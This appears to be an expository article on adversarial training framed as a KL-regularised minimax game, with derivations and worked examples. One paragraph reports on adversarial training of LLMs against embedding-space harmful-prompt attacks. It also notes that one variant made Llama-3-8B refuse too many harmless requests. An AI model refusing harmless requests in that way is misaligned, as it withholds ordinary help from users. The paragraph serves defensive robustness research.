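# Adversarial training as a minimax problem with a KL-regularised adversary

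## The game between a model and an adversary

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making machine-learning models reliable under bad conditions, such as inputs that an attacker has altered or data that differ from the training set. Every method sets a second player, the adversary, against the model during training. The adversary searches for conditions under which the model makes large errors, and the model learns to make smaller errors under those conditions. This is a minimax problem, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. Mathematicians have studied such problems since John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928. A KL-regularised adversary chooses a probability distribution over attacks and incurs a penalty that grows as the distribution moves away from a fixed reference distribution.

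### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training has no adversary. A model, for instance a neural network that labels images, has parameters $\theta$, and a loss function gives a number $\ell_i(\theta)$ for how badly the model does on the $i$-th of $n$ training examples. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(\theta).$$

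Empirical risk minimisation trains a model to minimise its average loss on the training set. That average can be low even when the loss on a few examples is very high, and it is little guarantee of a low loss on data from elsewhere. An attacker can also take an image that a classifier labels correctly, change it too slightly for a person to notice, and get a wrong label with high probability.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence that became standard. They replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss within the attacker's reach:

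$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $D$ the distribution of the data, $\delta$ the perturbation and $r$ the largest perturbation allowed. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice the attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps in a direction that raises the loss and moves the image back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. After the attack, the model takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images, and the cycle repeats.

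The formula guarantees that if the inner maximum is small, no allowed perturbation can cause a large loss. But this guarantee applies to the true maximum, and PGD finds only a local one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though isolated, higher maxima could still exist, as they acknowledge. Under the strongest attacks they tested, their networks were 89% accurate on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 46% accurate on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

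The usual choice of $L$ can mislead the adversary. A defender cares whether the predicted label is wrong, but that quantity jumps between 0 and 1, so it gives gradient methods no useful gradient. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, typically cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) gives an example with a picture of a dog and four possible labels. One perturbation leaves the model at 0.49 for "dog" and 0.51 for "cat", so the predicted label is wrong and the cross-entropy is 0.71. Another leaves it at 0.26 for "dog" and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the rest, so the predicted label is still right but the cross-entropy is 1.35. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy picks the second perturbation and fails to cause an error. *Algorithms for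 Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2025) concludes that the two players need different objectives, which would make the game non-zero-sum. This objection concerns the choice of loss, which the mathematics below takes as given.

### Letting the adversary choose a distribution

A separate line of work, in operations research, arrived at the same kind of problem from the other side. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set out its stages. Stochastic programming minimises the expected loss under a distribution that it assumes to be known exactly. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, drops the distribution and minimises the worst loss over a set of possible events. It tends to be over-cautious, because it treats a freak event like a common one. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst *expected* loss over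 a set of distributions:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

The idea goes back to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early work let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every distribution with a given mean and variance, including some very implausible ones. Later work mostly uses the distributions within some distance of a reference, usually the training data. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved that standard adversarial training is the special case of DRO in which the adversary can move each data point anywhere within the radius without penalty, but not beyond it.

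The KL-regularised game replaces the hard boundary of $\mathcal{Q}$ with a price:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_q \;\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\ell(\theta,z)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.
- $z$ is whatever the adversary can vary: a training example, a perturbation, a network, a way of acting.
- $\ell(\theta,z)$ is the model's loss when it meets $z$.
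- $q$ is the distribution over $z$ that the adversary chooses.
- $p_0$ is the reference distribution, where the adversary starts and which it pays to leave.
- $\lambda>0$ is the multiplier, the price per unit of KL divergence.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two distributions, with the expectation under $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{p_0(z)}\right].$$

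The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0)$ is zero when $q$ equals $p_0$ and positive otherwise. Suppose $p_0$ gives four training examples a probability of 1/4 each. An adversary that ignores two of them and splits its probability evenly over the others has a divergence of $\log 2\approx 0.69$. If it puts all its probability on one example, the divergence rises to $\log 4\approx 1.39$. Putting any probability on a fifth example, which $p_0$ does not contain, makes the divergence infinite. So the adversary can drop examples for a finite penalty but cannot add new ones. With the arguments in the other order, $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|q)$, dropping an example would make the divergence infinite, while adding a new one would not.

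*Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (Gladin, Kroshnin et al., 2025) gives exactly this objective for the case where $z$ is one of $n$ training examples. A very large $\lambda$ keeps the adversary at $p_0$ and recovers ordinary training, while a small $\lambda$ makes the adversary strong. Some papers replace the penalty with a hard limit on the divergence, called a KL budget. If $p_0$ does not depend on $\theta$, the penalty is constant in $\theta$ for any fixed $q$, so the model just minimises an expected loss. The game is still zero-sum, because the model minimises the same payoff that the adversary maximises.

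What $z$ is differs a great deal between papers, and so does whatever restrains the adversary.

| The adversary chooses | Meaning of the choice | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Example weights | A probability for each training example or group of examples | KL penalty towards the original weights |
| Input perturbations | A shift of each input | A fixed radius, sometimes with a KL penalty inside it |
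| Network weights | A shift of the model's own parameters | A size limit relative to the weights of each layer |
| Policies | A rule for acting, such as a driving policy or a language model that writes prompts | KL penalty towards a reference policy |

The objective of Gladin and colleagues belongs in the first row. So does *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), where the adversary spreads its probability over groups of training problems. In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel (2021) makes the adversary a neural network that generates data. The third row comes from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which uses a hard limit and no KL term. For policies, the adversary in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026)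 generates trajectories that lower a driving agent's return while staying close to a prior generator. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking and a defending language model, each with a KL penalty for moving away from its own reference. Each model also has its own reward, so the game need not be zero-sum.

"Adversarial weights" has two meanings in this literature. In DRO, weights are probabilities on training examples, so they are never negative and they sum to one. In work on neural networks, weights are the network's parameters, which can be any real numbers. The term can therefore refer to a skewed distribution over the training examples or to parameters changed to make the network perform worse. *Example weights* and *network weights* are unambiguous.

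### A game that no pair of fixed choices settles

A small game shows the main difficulty. The model and the adversary each choose left or right. The loss is 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

| | Adversary: left | Adversary: right |
|---|---|---|
| Model: left | 1 | 0 |
| Model: right | 0 | 1 |

If the model commits first, the adversary matches its choice, so the min-max value is 1. If the adversary commits first, the model picks the other side, so the max-min value is 0. A saddle point, or pure equilibrium, is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by moving alone. This game has no saddle point, because the model can lower the loss by switching in the two cells with loss 1, and the adversary can raise it by switching in the two cells with loss 0.

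Now let both players randomise. If the model goes left with probability $a$ and the adversary with probability $b$, the expected loss is

$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)=\tfrac12+2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right).$$

At $a=1/2$ the second term vanishes, so the loss is 1/2 whatever the adversary does. The loss is also 1/2 at $b=1/2$, whatever the model does. The pair of coin flips is therefore a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose probability distributions over their options. The order of play therefore no longer matters.

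The same thing can happen with real classifiers. Meunier and colleagues place half of the data at 0 on a line, with the label −1, and a quarter each at −1 and +1, with the label +1. The adversary may move every point by at most 1. The first classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the second only to the right of 1/2. Each is wrong on a quarter of the untouched data and on every point when facing the adversary. But the adversary can fool only one of them with the points at 0, the first by moving the points left or the second by moving them right. A model that flips a coin to choose between the classifiers therefore gets half of those points right on average, and its error rate falls from 1 to 3/4. The adversary's best reply is to flip a coin as well. If it always moved the points at 0 to the right, the model could use the first classifier and reduce its error rate to 1/2.

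### Who moves first, and what the minimax theorem needs

Moving second never hurts in a zero-sum game, because the second player sees the first player's move. Max-min is therefore always at most min-max. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) stress in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that in adversarial training the defender first picks a classifier and the attacker then picks noise for it. Attacks on a public model happen in this order, so min-max is the value that matters for safety. An algorithm that in effect solves max-min instead gives a loss that is too low.

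A minimax theorem states conditions under which the two numbers are equal. Roughly stated, the version Maurice Sion proved in 1958 requires both players to choose from convex sets, meaning that any blend of two options is also an option, and at least one of the sets to be compact (in finite dimensions, closed and bounded). It also requires the payoff to be convex in the minimiser's choice, concave in the maximiser's, and subject to mild continuity conditions. The left-right game does not meet these requirements because the set {left, right} contains no blends. It does meet them if the players randomise, because probabilities can be blended and the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities, and therefore both convex and concave.

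Convex strategy sets do not guarantee a pure equilibrium if the function lacks the right curvature. Jin and colleagues give the example $f(x,y)=\sin(x+y)$, where $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises. The player who moves second can set $x+y$ to any value, so min-max is 1 and max-min is −1. There is no pure equilibrium, not even a local one, because wherever the gradient is zero, the function curves the same way in both variables.

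The KL-regularised objective satisfies the theorem's conditions on the adversary's side, because the expected loss is linear in $q$ and subtracting the KL divergence makes the objective strictly concave. But the loss of a neural network is not convex in $\theta$, so the conditions fail on the model's side. A solution to the sequential problem still exists whenever the payoff is continuous and both sets are compact, but Jin and colleagues note that finding it is NP-hard in general. Simple gradient steps by both players can also cycle without converging.

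Meunier and colleagues proved that the min-max and max-min values are equal for standard adversarial training if the model can randomise over whole networks and the loss is bounded and reasonably continuous. The practical benefit is less clear. On CIFAR-10, their mixtures of two or more networks beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point of accuracy under attack. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

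### What the penalty changes

Without a penalty, an adversary that moves second has no reason to use a distribution. The expected loss under $q$ is an average of losses, and an average never exceeds its largest term, so the adversary does at least as well by putting all its probability on a single worst point. Meunier and colleagues prove that, against a fixed model, an attacker that perturbs each input at random is exactly as powerful as one that moves each input to a single point.

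The penalty discourages that concentration. In the left-right game, suppose $p_0$ is a fair coin, $\lambda=1$, and the model has committed to left. An adversary that always plays left gets a loss of 1 minus a penalty of $\log 2$, for a net payoff of 0.31. Staying at the fair coin incurs no penalty and yields 0.50. The best choice is to play left with probability 0.73, which yields 0.62. In general, the best response multiplies $p_0$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. It keeps some probability on every option that $p_0$ allows but shifts probability towards those with higher loss.

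A spread-out response also gives the model more reliable gradients. Cevher uses the example of an adversary that picks $\delta$ between −1 and 1 to maximise $\delta\theta$. The worst-case loss is $|\theta|$, which is lowest at $\theta=0$. At that point every $\delta$ gives the same loss, and an adversary that returns $\delta=1$ produces a gradient of 1, which pushes the model away from the optimum. With a KL penalty the best response is unique. If $p_0$ is uniform, the best response at $\theta=0$ is $p_0$ itself, so the average gradient is zero and the model stays at the optimum. Cevher adds that lacking a guarantee against steps away from the optimum does not seem to matter much in practice, so this advantage is mainly theoretical.

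Sampling attacks from a distribution does not by itself make training adversarial. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) draw perturbed images from a distribution that favours images close to the original and images with a high loss, but they then weight each sample by a factor that shrinks exponentially with its loss. This weight cancels the preference for high loss, so the bound that they maximise is, up to constants, minus the average loss under random noise around the image. That is the target they aim for, and it is sensible if the threat is random noise, but it corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$ in the game above, where the adversary cannot move away from the noise distribution at all.

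The penalty also does not remove the advantage of moving second. In the left-right game with $\lambda=1$, the min-max value is 0.62 when the model must commit to one side first. If the adversary commits first, its best plan is the fair coin, and the value is 0.50. Without the penalty, and with an adversary that may randomise, these values are 1 and 0.50. The penalty therefore shrinks the gap from 0.50 to 0.12. A larger $\lambda$ would shrink it further, but no finite $\lambda$ closes it, because the model still has only two options.

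## The adversary's best response under a KL penalty

Against a fixed model, the adversary's problem has an exact solution. With the model held still, $\theta$ can drop out of the notation, so that $\ell(z)$ is simply the loss in case $z$. The adversary looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[\ell(z)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

### Deriving the tilted distribution

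Suppose there are finitely many cases, so that $q$ is a list of probabilities that sum to one. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $q(z)$ is

$$\ell(z)-\lambda\log\frac{q(z)}{p_0(z)}-\lambda.$$

At the maximum this number must be the same for every case. Otherwise the adversary could gain by moving a little probability from a case with a smaller derivative to a case with a larger one. So there is a constant $F$ with

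$$\ell(z)-\lambda\log\frac{q(z)}{p_0(z)}=F\quad\text{for every } z.$$

Solving for $q$ gives $q(z)=p_0(z)\,e^{(\ell(z)-F)/\lambda}$, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes $F$. The result is the tilted distribution $q^*$, together with the log-sum-exp loss $F$:

$$q^*(z)=\frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\ell(z)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]},\qquad F=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

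This argument finds a candidate, but it does not yet prove that the candidate beats every other $q$. For that, take the logarithm of the first formula and rearrange it to $\ell(z)=F+\lambda\log\frac{q^*(z)}{p_0(z)}$. Substituting this for the loss in $J$ gives

$$J(q)=F+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{q^*}{p_0}\Big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{q}{p_0}\Big]=F-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

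The first term does not depend on $q$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $q=q^*$. The maximum is therefore $F$, and only the tilted distribution attains it. *Information on trajectories* (2026) gives the same identity for general distributions, including continuous ones.

The identity also implies that playing $q$ instead of $q^*$ lowers the adversary's objective by $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*)$. This matters for adversaries built from neural networks, which only approximate $q^*$.

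With the adversary solved for, the minimax problem becomes a plain minimisation:

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_0}\Big[e^{\ell(\theta,z)/\lambda}\Big].$$

### Who found it

Mathematicians usually write the result with $f=\ell/\lambda$, as $\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^f]=\sup_q\{\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0)\}$, and call it the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) cites a 1975 paper by Donsker and Varadhan for it. However, *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses their names only for the formula that fixes the two distributions and expresses the KL divergence as a supremum over functions. It attributes the version used here, which fixes the function and takes the supremum over distributions, to J. Willard Gibbs. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) also describes the principle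 as essentially Gibbs's, and traces rigorous treatments back to Kullback and Sanov.

*Partitioning a macroscopic system into independent subsystems* (2017) explains that in Gibbs's setting the formula relates free energy to energy minus temperature times entropy. The multiplier $\lambda$ corresponds to the temperature, which is why many machine-learning papers call it "temperature".

The adversary came from robust control theory, which seeks ways to control a system that work even if the model of the system is somewhat wrong. In *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) linked that theory to economists' accounts of choice under uncertainty, citing earlier control work by Dupuis, James and Petersen (1998). Their decision maker has one approximate model of the economy, does not fully trust it, and maximises expected utility against a second player. The second player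 picks a distribution to make that utility low, subject to a penalty proportional to the distribution's KL divergence from the model. Hansen and Sargent called this the multiplier problem, because the penalty's coefficient can be read as the Lagrange multiplier on a hard limit on the divergence.

In operations research, *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Hong, 2013) solved the problem with the hard limit for general distributions, discrete or continuous. Hu and Hong changed the adversary's variable from $q$ to the ratio $q/p_0$, derived the same exponential tilt, and reduced the minimax problem to a single minimisation. Calafiore (2007) and Wang and colleagues (2010) had already used KL limits, according to Love and Bayraksan's *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*.

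### Three losses, worked through

Take three equally likely cases with losses 0, 1 and 4. The average loss is 5/3, or about 1.67. Let $\lambda=4$.

1. Divide each loss by 4 and exponentiate: $e^0=1$, $e^{0.25}\approx1.284$, $e^1\approx2.718$.
2. The three numbers add up to 5.002. Dividing each by this sum gives the adversary's probabilities: 0.20, 0.26 and 0.54.
3. The average of the three numbers is 1.667. Its logarithm is 0.511, and four times that is 2.05, the log-sum-exp loss.
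4. The expected loss under the new probabilities is $0.26\times1+0.54\times4\approx2.43$. The KL divergence is 0.096, so the penalty is $4\times0.096\approx0.39$, and $2.43-0.39$ is again 2.05, up to rounding.

The tilt gives the adversary a higher net payoff than either putting all probability on the worst case or staying at the reference distribution. The worst case alone gives a loss of 4 minus a KL penalty of $4\log3\approx4.39$, for a net payoff of −0.39, while the reference distribution gives 1.67.

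Other values of $\lambda$ give the following.

| $\lambda$ | Adversary's probabilities | Expected loss under $q^*$ | KL divergence | Log-sum-exp loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28, 0.31, 0.41 | 1.97 | 0.015 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.20, 0.26, 0.54 | 2.43 | 0.096 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.94 | 3.79 | 0.82 | 2.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.10 | 3.73 |

Even in the last row the first two probabilities are positive, about one in nine million and one in 160,000.

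Only differences between losses affect the tilt. Adding 10 to every loss does not change the probabilities and adds 10 to the log-sum-exp loss. Doubling every loss has the same effect on the probabilities as halving $\lambda$, so a value of $\lambda$ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the losses.

As $\lambda$ grows, the log-sum-exp loss falls towards the average. It never goes below it, by Jensen's inequality, which puts the logarithm of an average above the average of the logarithms. For large $\lambda$, expanding the exponential and then the logarithm gives

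$$F\approx\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\ell]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(\ell)}{2\lambda}.$$

So a weak adversary amounts to a penalty on the variance of the loss. In the example, the variance is 2.89. At $\lambda=10$ the approximation gives 1.81, which is correct to two decimals. At $\lambda=4$ it gives 2.03, which is slightly too low. At $\lambda=1$ it gives 3.11, while the true value is 2.97. At $\lambda=0.25$ it gives 7.44, which is more than the largest loss.

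At the other end, as $\lambda$ goes to zero, the log-sum-exp loss rises to the maximum. If the worst case has probability $p$ under the reference distribution, then

$$\ell_{\max}-\lambda\log\tfrac1p\;\le\;F\;\le\;\ell_{\max}.$$

The lower bound is the payoff from putting all the probability on the worst case. With $p=1/3$ and $\lambda=0.25$ it equals 3.73, so the adversary is putting almost all the probability there. If $p$ were one in a million, $\lambda$ would have to be much smaller to concentrate the adversary this much, because $\log(1/p)$ would be 13.8 instead of 1.1.

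### Risk aversion without an adversary

The expression $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ no longer contains the adversary. Financial mathematicians call it the entropic risk measure, and insurers have used it to set premiums. It is the objective of someone who is sure of the probabilities $p_0$ but dislikes large losses enough to weight losses exponentially. Training against a KL-penalised adversary therefore produces the same model as training with exponential risk aversion.

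Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, showed that this coincidence is special to KL. Many other penalties describe a sensible decision maker who fears an adversary, and many other curves describe one who weighs outcomes unevenly, but the two families overlap only where the penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence and the curve is exponential, or where there is no aversion at all. This is an argument for KL over other penalties, though it matters more in a theory of choice than in a training run, where nobody needs the second interpretation.

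Strzalecki argues that choices can distinguish the two readings only when there are two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Most people are indifferent between the colours in either urn but would rather bet on the first urn, a pattern known as the Ellsberg paradox. Let a lost bet have loss 1 and a won bet loss 0, and let the adversary tilt only the unknown mix, with $\lambda=1$ and a reference distribution that gives each colour equal probability. The known urn has an expected loss of 0.50. The unknown urn has a log-sum-exp loss of $\log\frac{1+e}{2}\approx0.62$, so the decision maker prefers the known urn, as most people do. Someone who applied the same exponential curve to both urns would be indifferent between them.

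### The model's gradient

The model now has to lower $F(\theta)=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{\ell(\theta,z)/\lambda}]$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta F=\lambda\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\,\nabla_\theta\ell/\lambda\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q^*}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,z)\big].$$

The gradient is the average of the per-case gradients under the tilted distribution. In code, one computes the losses, turns them into probabilities, treats those probabilities as constants, and takes an ordinary weighted training step.

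No derivative passes through $q^*$, even though $q^*$ depends on $\theta$. A small change in $\theta$ changes the adversary's probabilities by small amounts that sum to zero. Each of these changes affects the payoff at the rate $\ell(z)-\lambda\log\frac{q^*(z)}{p_0(z)}-\lambda$. By the condition that defined the tilt, this rate is the same for every case at the best response, so the effects on the payoff cancel to first order.

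To see how the reweighting affects training, suppose $\theta$ is a single number and raising it slightly raises the first two losses and lowers the third, all at a rate of 1. The plain average of the gradients is $+0.33$, so ordinary training lowers $\theta$ and increases the worst-case loss. Under the tilt at $\lambda=4$, the gradient is $0.20+0.26-0.54\approx-0.09$, so training raises $\theta$ instead. At $\lambda=1$, the gradient is $-0.87$.

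Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the same rule for other penalties, with $q^*$ replaced by whatever distribution attains the maximum. They also examine a bias that ordinary training does not have. The denominator of the tilt is an average over all the data, but large-scale training uses only a small random batch at each step, and computing the tilt within each batch gives a biased gradient. With batches of one case, the log-sum-exp loss is just the loss of that case, so training minimises the plain average whatever $\lambda$ is. The batch value is too low on average, and larger batches reduce the bias. In experiments with other penalties, on digits and on ImageNet photographs, Levy and colleagues found the resulting error negligible with batches as small as 10. How well that carries over to KL should depend on $\lambda$,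 because a small $\lambda$ makes the denominator depend on a few rare cases.

### What is convex and what is not

The adversary's objective $J$ is strictly concave in $q$, so its only local maximum is the global one, even when the loss has many local maxima in $z$. The KL-regularised adversary spreads its probability over all of these peaks. Projected gradient descent, which searches for a single worst perturbation, can get stuck at a local maximum that is not global.

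The remaining difficulty is computing the average $\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$. A computer can evaluate it exactly for a finite training set, but for all perturbations of an image, or all prompts that a language model could write, we have to estimate it from samples, and the samples that contribute most may be very rare. Suppose one case in a million has a loss of 10 and the others have a loss of 0, with $\lambda=0.5$. The rare case contributes $e^{20}/10^6\approx485$ to the average and the others contribute 1, so the log-sum-exp loss is 3.09 and the adversary gives the rare case 99.8% of its probability. But a thousand samples from $p_0$ will miss the rare case 99.9% of the time, and the estimated loss will then be 0.

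Hu and Hong note that if $\ell(\theta,z)$ is convex in $\theta$ for every $z$, as in linear regression with squared error, the log-sum-exp loss is also convex in $\theta$. For a deep network, the log-sum-exp loss is not convex. With a single training case it equals the ordinary loss at every $\lambda$, so no choice of $\lambda$ can remove the non-convexity of the network's loss. The formula solves the adversary's maximisation exactly, but the model's minimisation remains at least as hard as ordinary training.

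### Excluded cases and heavy tails

The tilted distribution is $p_0$ times a positive factor, so it gives positive probability to exactly the cases that $p_0$ does. Hu and Hong contrast this with much of robust optimisation, where the worst distribution often puts all its probability on a handful of points. The drawback is that if the training data contain no pictures taken at night, the adversary can never make the model train on one, however small $\lambda$ is. A low log-sum-exp loss therefore gives a guarantee only for reweightings of the reference distribution.

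If losses under $p_0$ have no upper limit, the formula requires $\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ to be finite, which depends on how quickly larger losses become less likely.

- If the loss has a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the average is finite for every $\lambda$. The tilt moves the mean to $m+s^2/\lambda$ and keeps the variance, and the log-sum-exp loss is exactly $m+s^2/(2\lambda)$.
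- If the loss has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that a loss above $t$ has probability $e^{-t}$, the average is finite only for $\lambda>1$.
- If the probability of a loss above $t$ falls like a power of $t$, as it often does for financial losses, the average is infinite for every $\lambda$.

If losses are exponentially distributed with mean 1, an adversary that moves a small share $s$ of its probability to losses around $t$ gains about $st$. The log-ratio there is about $t$, so the penalty is about $\lambda st$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the gain exceeds the penalty by an amount that grows without limit as $t$ grows. When the tail follows a power law, the log-ratio grows only like $\log t$, so for any $\lambda$ the gain exceeds the penalty once $t$ is large enough.

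Hu and Hong prove that with such tails the worst-case expected loss is infinite even under a hard KL budget, however small. They extend the result to several other distances, including total variation and Hellinger distance, because a small KL divergence makes those small too.

On a finite training set the log-sum-exp loss is always finite, but under a power law it grows without bound as data accumulate. With $n$ examples it is at least the largest loss minus $\lambda\log n$, and the largest loss outgrows $\log n$. One remedy is to cap the ratio $q/p_0$. Hu and Hong suggest bounds of this kind, and Levy and colleagues define an objective that combines a cap with a KL penalty. If losses are never negative and no case can have more than, say, ten times its original probability, the adversary's expected loss is at most ten times the average, so it is finite whenever the average is.

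### Other ways to price the adversary's moves

Penalties other than KL can also lead to a workable problem. Den Hertog, De Waegenaere and colleagues (2011) studied robust linear problems with a family of divergences, including KL, Hellinger and χ², and found most of them tractable. Penalties differ in how sharply they make the adversary react to a high loss and in whether they let it put probability on new cases. In the table, $c$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and the χ² penalty is half the average squared deviation of $q/p_0$ from 1.

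| Penalty | Probability of a case | Losses 0, 1, 4 at $\lambda=1$ | Cases outside $p_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p_0)$ | $p_0\,e^{(\ell-c)/\lambda}$ | 0.02, 0.05, 0.94 | Never |
| Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\Vert q)$ | $p_0\,\lambda/(c-\ell)$ | 0.08, 0.10, 0.83 | If their loss is high enough |
| χ² | $p_0\max(0,\,1+(\ell-c)/\lambda)$ | 0, 0, 1 | Never |
| Wasserstein | Each case moves to a new place | Depends on the distances | At a price per unit of distance |

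The χ² adversary can give a case zero probability, which the KL adversary never does. When the χ² adversary gives every case positive probability, its best payoff is exactly the average plus the variance divided by $2\lambda$. Under KL, this expression is only an approximation.

Reverse KL lets the adversary put probability on cases that $p_0$ excludes. It penalises taking probability away from the cases in $p_0$, wherever that probability goes. If we add a fourth case that has a loss of 10 and is excluded by $p_0$, its probability stays at zero under KL, but under reverse KL with $\lambda=1$ the adversary gives it 87%. A loss just above 4.40 would have been enough for it to get some probability. Such an adversary is useful only if someone has first listed the admissible cases, because it will move probability to the worst case on the list, however implausible.

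Wasserstein distance, also called Kantorovich distance, does make plausibility matter for new cases, through a notion of how far apart two cases are. The distance between two distributions is the least total work needed to turn one into the other, counting probability times the distance it travels. Love and Bayraksan cite Pflug and Wozabal (2007) for an early use of it, in choosing a portfolio. If $d(z,z')$ is the distance between two cases, the adversary's best payoff is

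$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_0}\Big[\max_{z'}\big\{\ell(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')\big\}\Big].$$

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the adversary moves a training example to a nearby point only if the loss rises by more than the penalty. Suppose the loss rises by 3 per unit of distance from a training image, up to a distance of 1, and then stays flat. At $\lambda=2$ the adversary moves the image by 1, which raises the loss by 3 for a penalty of 2. At $\lambda=4$ it leaves the image where it is. A KL penalty can't limit changes by distance in this way, because it depends only on the ratio of the probabilities and not on whether two images look alike. But maximising over $z'$ is again a search over individual points, in which gradient methods can get stuck at local maxima. The method also needs a meaningful distance, which is easier to define for pixels than for sentences.

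A training method can use both kinds of move. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) starts from methods that shift the numerical representation of each harmful prompt to draw out a harmful answer. It leaves that attack unchanged and replaces the average of the resulting losses with a log-sum-exp loss, so that a KL adversary reweights the prompts. On Mistral-7B, this cut the average attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, from 44% to 21% for one of the underlying methods. On Llama-3-8B, one variant cut the rate from 6% to zero, but the model's score on harmless requests fell to 65% because it refused too many of them. The test used only 40 harmful requests for each kind of attack, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 44% to 21% is too large for a few requests to explain.

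## How the multiplier sets the adversary's strength

So far the adversary has faced a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of KL divergence. A KL budget $\varepsilon$ replaces this penalty with a limit: the divergence may be at most $\varepsilon$. A budget is easier to interpret than a penalty because it limits how far the data may shift, whatever the scale of the losses. If the adversary can choose any distribution, each budget has a matching $\lambda$, which we can find with a short calculation.

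### From a budget to a price

With the model held still, the adversary with a budget maximises $\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$ over all $q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0)\le\varepsilon$. Take any such $q$ and any $\lambda\ge0$. The unused budget is never negative, so adding $\lambda$ times the unused budget cannot lower the payoff:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]+\lambda\big(\varepsilon-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0)\big)\;\le\;\lambda\varepsilon+F(\lambda).$$

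Here $F(\lambda)$ is the log-sum-exp loss, the most that the adversary can get from expected loss minus $\lambda$ times the divergence. Every $\lambda$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst expected loss. The lowest of these bounds is exact:

$$\max_{q:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

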